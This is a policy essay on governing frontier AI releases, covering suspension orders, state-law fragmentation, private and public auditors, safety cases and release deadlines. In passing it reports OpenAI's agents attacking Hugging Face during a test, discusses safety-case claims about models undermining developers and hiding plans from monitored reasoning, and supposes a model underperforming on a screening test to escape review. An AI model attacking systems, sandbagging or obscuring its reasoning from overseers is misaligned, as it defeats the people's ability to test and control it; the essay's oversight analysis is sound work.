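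Requiring a judge means the government has to state its evidence and let the developer answer it, which would have helped with Fable 5. It also makes it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes.

The disadvantage is the time it takes. Suppose a model earns its developer and customers $50 million a day, and officials believe it could be doing $1 billion of harm a day. Suspending it immediately has the lower expected cost if there is more than a one-in-20 chance that they are right, because $50 million is a twentieth of $1 billion. A longer court case doesn't change that threshold, but it increases the loss from a mistake. After ten days, a wrongful suspension would have cost $500 million, while leaving a dangerous model running would have cost $10 billion.

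An order that takes effect immediately therefore makes sense for emergencies of this kind, especially if a judge can lift it within days, as California's experts propose. The case for requiring a judge's approval first is much stronger when the government only thinks a developer's tests were inadequate, because the expected harm from each day of delay is lower, the evidence is more open to dispute, and an official who can act alone may be too cautious.

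Unreleased models are hard for a court to judge because there are no victims yet and the evidence may consist of ambiguous tests. That uncertainty hurts whichever side has the burden of proof, whether the government must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must prove that it is safe. Because good tests barely exist, the choice of who bears the burden could decide many cases before either side presents its evidence.

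### Fragmentation, and why developers support some of this

Developers also object that different state rules will multiply their paperwork. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, Illinois gives 72 hours, and California's experts want 48 hours, but a company can satisfy all three by meeting the shortest deadline. Under SB 813, California's agency must also accept, as far as practicable, audits that a company has already had for substantially similar requirements, so one audit might serve more than one state.

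The objection would be more serious if states set conflicting tests or several of them could order a shutdown. A developer might then have to design its safeguards for the strictest state, or switch off a model nationwide because one governor was alarmed. A single federal standard would avoid this, and it could also be based on classified evidence that a state agency can't easily obtain. But if Congress replaced state laws with voluntary testing alone, it would remove the only compulsory audits in the country. Wiblin reports that a federal override has almost no chance of passing during the rest of this Congress, and considers a court challenge the bigger risk to California's plan.

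Developers support some proposals. Anthropic drafted its own bill and welcomed the November report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. Such support makes commercial sense, because a company that already pays for careful testing loses less business to careless rivals if they have to test too, and a large company can afford an auditor more easily than a small one.

A developer's draft is likely to be well informed about what evaluators can do, which is valuable in a field this new. It is also likely to be most generous to developers on the points that affect them most. The obvious example in Anthropic's draft is that the government would have to win a court order before it could block a model.

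## Dividing the release decision for a frontier model

The American proposals differ on who could stop a release, but they give less detail on how to divide the many judgments that go into the decision. Researchers have worked on that division since at least 2020, and most would share the work between government and private bodies.

### What researchers have proposed

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an early proposal for licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would buy regulation from one of these regulators. In theory the regulators couldn't compete by being lenient, because each would have to achieve the government's outcomes to keep its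 license.

This depends on measurable outcomes. A government can measure how easily consumers get credit, one of the 2023 paper's examples, and drop a private regulator if the banks it oversees fall short. But a private regulator responsible for biological weapons risk could use worthless tests for ten years and still have a perfect record if no attack happened in that time.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar but voluntary scheme. A developer that chose certification by a licensed private body would get legal protection, and would lose it if it broke that body's rules. California considered nearly the same arrangement in SB 813 but dropped it.

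*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. All of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outsiders examining AI often lacked. The survey also shows that a government tester can fail to test for an important problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition software but for years didn't compare its accuracy across demographic groups, until an outside audit drew attention to the problem. It then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Other researchers also need enough access to look for problems that the official test leaves out, whoever makes the official finding.

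*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine oversight systems, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing when the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, and compliance was expensive to check. For AI, the paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's management and security, and run simpler tests that need only the model's answers.

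Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe how other industries divide the work but don't measure how well each arrangement protects people. They count aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved, yet the FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier models, and sets out what they would need to do first. Carpenter and Ezell had examined the comparison with medicines in *An FDA for AI*. The comparison is imperfect because a drug is a fixed substance that doctors give for particular diseases, while a model may change every few weeks and has thousands of uses. A drug trial can also show whether patients recover, but nobody can run a trial of the harm that regulators fear most from a model.

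*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent proposal, sets out four levels of audit, graded by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon and consider the top two impossible for now.

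If an audit's level were stated, the public would know how far to trust it. TÜV Rheinland's certificate for PIP looked like any other, although the auditors had never tested an implant. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but these rules would also restrict their employers.

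### A standard for the delegate to apply

A more basic obstacle to copying aviation is that many dangerous capabilities of AI models have no agreed test or pass mark. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, by contrast, judged whether a design met rules that the FAA had written.

Suppose a law said that a model must not give significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Testers would have to decide whether to assume a chemistry student or an experienced virologist, how many attempts to allow, and how much help was significant. A regulator that let the developer determine whether the model complied would also let the developer decide what "safe" meant.

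Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of outside review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework, as the company applies it, is good enough to control the risk. Reviewers can start on compliance now. In the most modest version the paper describes, one of the big accounting firms does the review, the company tells the public only that it took place, and the company does not have to wait for the result before releasing a model. Such a review would reveal almost nothing about whether a model was safe.

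OpenAI cites ISO 42001, a formal standard, as an influence in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but that standard concerns how an organization manages AI and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) find that existing standards still address only parts of the process, though newer work, including ISO/IEC 42119, is extending the technical basis for testing AI throughout its life.

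In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards that would define good evidence and set minimum requirements for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The same month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself.

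*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority, SAFA, is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. The Information describes SAFA as going ahead without government oversight, so the companies could end up writing the standard together instead of separately. A shared standard would at least stop one company from quietly loosening its own.

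By December there was still no shared pass mark. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI had proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed capability limits, but had not specified the limits or how developers would pass the check.

### Safety cases

Some industries require a safety case for products that don't fit a simple pass mark. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

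A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. According to thezvi, the evaluator Apollo Research is examining four such claims at OpenAI: that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke them to do it, that they haven't tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that their written reasoning would reveal any plan to do it.

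A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest claim, which here may be the last one, because GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. But someone still has to judge whether the whole argument is strong enough, and the developer chooses how to present the argument.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues "any frontier reinforcement learning training run", which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a long-term goal. Asking for documentation this early makes sense because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no release decision was due.

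卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that under the guidelines, another employee writes a dissenting report on each case, which the training team must answer. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November 18 the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

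The compulsory dissent could have helped at Boeing, where colleagues discounted an engineer's worries about MCAS. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that models weren't being monitored properly during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. A manager with a veto may feel the same pressure, so there is good reason to show the safety case to someone outside the company.

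### An illustration: one release, five findings

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model that is clearly more capable than any available to the public. The developer will run it on its own servers and may publish the weights later. The release depends on five findings, and a simple rule determines who is responsible for each.

If a mistake could cause severe, irreversible harm and there is no agreed test, the regulator decides whether to release the model. If only one of those conditions holds, an auditor assigned by the regulator decides. If neither holds, the developer decides. The more likely an undetected error is, the more often someone else repeats the work. This resembles EASA's method for deciding how closely to examine a project, but also takes into account whether there is an agreed test.

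| Finding | Who has the information? | Can an outsider repeat the test? | Chance of an undetected error | Harm from an error | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The released model is the one tested | Developer | Yes, easily | Low | Usually correctable | Developer |
| Dangerous capabilities are below the threshold | Developer, and government for classified threats | Partly; no agreed test | Fairly high | Possibly catastrophic and permanent | Regulator |
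| The safeguards hold | Developer | Yes, by attacking them; no agreed pass mark | High | Serious but mostly correctable | Auditor |
| The weights are secure | Developer, and government for foreign spies | Mostly, using established methods | Moderate | Permanent once someone steals them | Auditor |
| Later changes will trigger a new review | Developer | Yes, if the triggers are precise | Moderate | Usually correctable | Developer |

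The developer can show that it is releasing the model it tested by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters them. It also has to record the safeguards and settings, which can change after outsiders have tested them, as happened with GPT-5.5. An auditor can check a random sample of releases the same way, so a false declaration would be risky, as it is for a carmaker whose brakes NHTSA might test.

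The capability finding is much harder. Suppose testers give the model 50 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is 1 in 100 and the attempts are independent, it had a 61% chance of failing all 50, and an attacker who tried 500 times would almost certainly succeed. The regulator has to decide how many attempts to require and how many of them must fail. It would also need a version of the model without safeguards, and help from the developer's engineers to get the model's best performance.

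A model above the threshold can still be safe enough to release, as OpenAI judged Astra to be, but its safeguards then have to prevent the catastrophic harm. By the same rule, the regulator would take over from the auditor in deciding whether they do.

For a less dangerous model, an assigned auditor could spend a fixed number of hours before every major release trying to get around the safeguards. If the developer later wanted to publish the weights, the auditor's results would be of little use, and the regulator would have to judge the model without its safeguards before publication.

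Security is more suitable for private auditors because they already audit it in other industries. The developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own security. DT Next reports that outside researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed the company's code. But auditors can also leak information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An auditor should therefore work on the developer's premises with limited access. The requirements could be stricter for more dangerous models, just as the Pentagon's are stricter for more sensitive information.

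Developers change their products too often for anyone else to approve each update. The regulator could write precise triggers for a new review, such as a set amount of extra training, a large rise in a capability score or the removal of a safeguard. The developer would apply these triggers and record every change, and auditors would check a random sample of the changes. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit finding lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it stops being true. Even a simple trigger, such as "the system can move the stabilizer further", would have required a new review of Boeing's MCAS redesign.

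Some triggers would require more access than evaluators have now. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the researchers OpenAI fired in October say they had raised concerns internally about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. An auditor who can't see a model's architecture, like METR at Anthropic, couldn't check whether a new design had made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The developer would therefore have to show the design to the regulator in confidence.

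### Staff and computing power

The regulator would still need people who could judge the capability finding. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders doubt that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise or money to examine frontier models properly. Insiders planning their own safety body may be inclined to say this, but the EU's AI Office has similar trouble hiring.

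Dividing the decision reduces the number of testers the regulator needs. Suppose developers release 40 models a year, of which ten clearly go beyond what is already available. If four testers spend three months on each of those ten, the regulator needs ten full-time testers. Testing all 40 models the same way would take 40 testers. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff for auditing, but they also note that the industry has few leading developers, which keeps the number of audits manageable.

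This saving depends on choosing the right ten. A developer could describe a new model as a small improvement, so the regulator would need to give all 40 the same short test. A model that underperformed on that test could escape the full review, so there is good reason to fully review a few of the other 30, chosen at random.

Computing power is probably a smaller problem, because running a finished model takes far less of it than training one. The regulator could run most tests on the developer's servers, but it should run some secret ones on machines it controls, so that the developer can't see the questions and train its next model on them. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for public testing through a mix of taxes and industry fees. Fees paid to a regulator are less risky than fees paid to an auditor the developer chooses, because the developer can't switch to another regulator.

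### Delay and approval by default

A review can also delay uses that make people safer. The sooner defenders have a model that finds software flaws as well as Astra does, the sooner they can fix those flaws. If attackers already have an equally capable model, holding back the new one mostly hurts defenders.

The regulator could let vetted defenders use the model during the review, as OpenAI did when it gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. This wouldn't help every defender, since a large bank is more likely to get access than the volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. Models that add little to what attackers already have could skip the full capability review.

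A deadline after which models are approved by default, as in the American AI Security Act, limits the delay for everyone else. But difficult cases take longest. Suppose two of the 40 models are dangerous, and the regulator finishes on time for 90% of the harmless ones but only half of the dangerous ones. On average, 3.8 harmless models and one dangerous one would be released by default. About one in five of the models released by default would be dangerous, compared with one in 20 of all models.

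The default when a deadline is missed could differ between findings. If an auditor missed the deadline for checking the safeguards of a less dangerous model, the developer could release the model on its own servers, because it can correct most mistakes there. If the regulator missed the deadline on dangerous capabilities, the developer could serve a limited number of vetted customers, much as Zoox may run a limited number of robotaxis. It could never publish the weights by default. A slow regulator could still keep a useful model from most customers under this rule, so the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

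### Misuse and capture

Officials with the power to refuse a release could use it against a company they dislike, or demand favors in return for approval. The largest developers could also influence the standard so that smaller rivals struggle to meet it. 李 reports that some people in the industry already have this worry about SAFA, particularly for developers who publish their weights.

The law could reduce these risks by letting the regulator refuse a release only for listed dangers, such as biological weapons, and never for a model's political slant. The regulator would have to publish its reasons with secrets removed, and a judge with a security clearance could quickly review the removed parts. Smaller developers and independent researchers should have a say in the standard. These protections would be weakest when the evidence was classified, because outside experts couldn't challenge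 it.

Deadlines stop officials from punishing a company by never deciding. But if a missed deadline means automatic approval, officials can also help a favored company by doing nothing, and nobody has to sign a finding that the model is safe. To prevent this, the law could require a named official to state publicly, when a deadline passes, which tests remain unfinished and why.

Without such a review, the government could still use export controls to stop a release, as it did with Claude Fable 5. A power with a written standard, a deadline and an appeal would probably be harder to abuse, provided the same law barred officials from using export controls to get around it.
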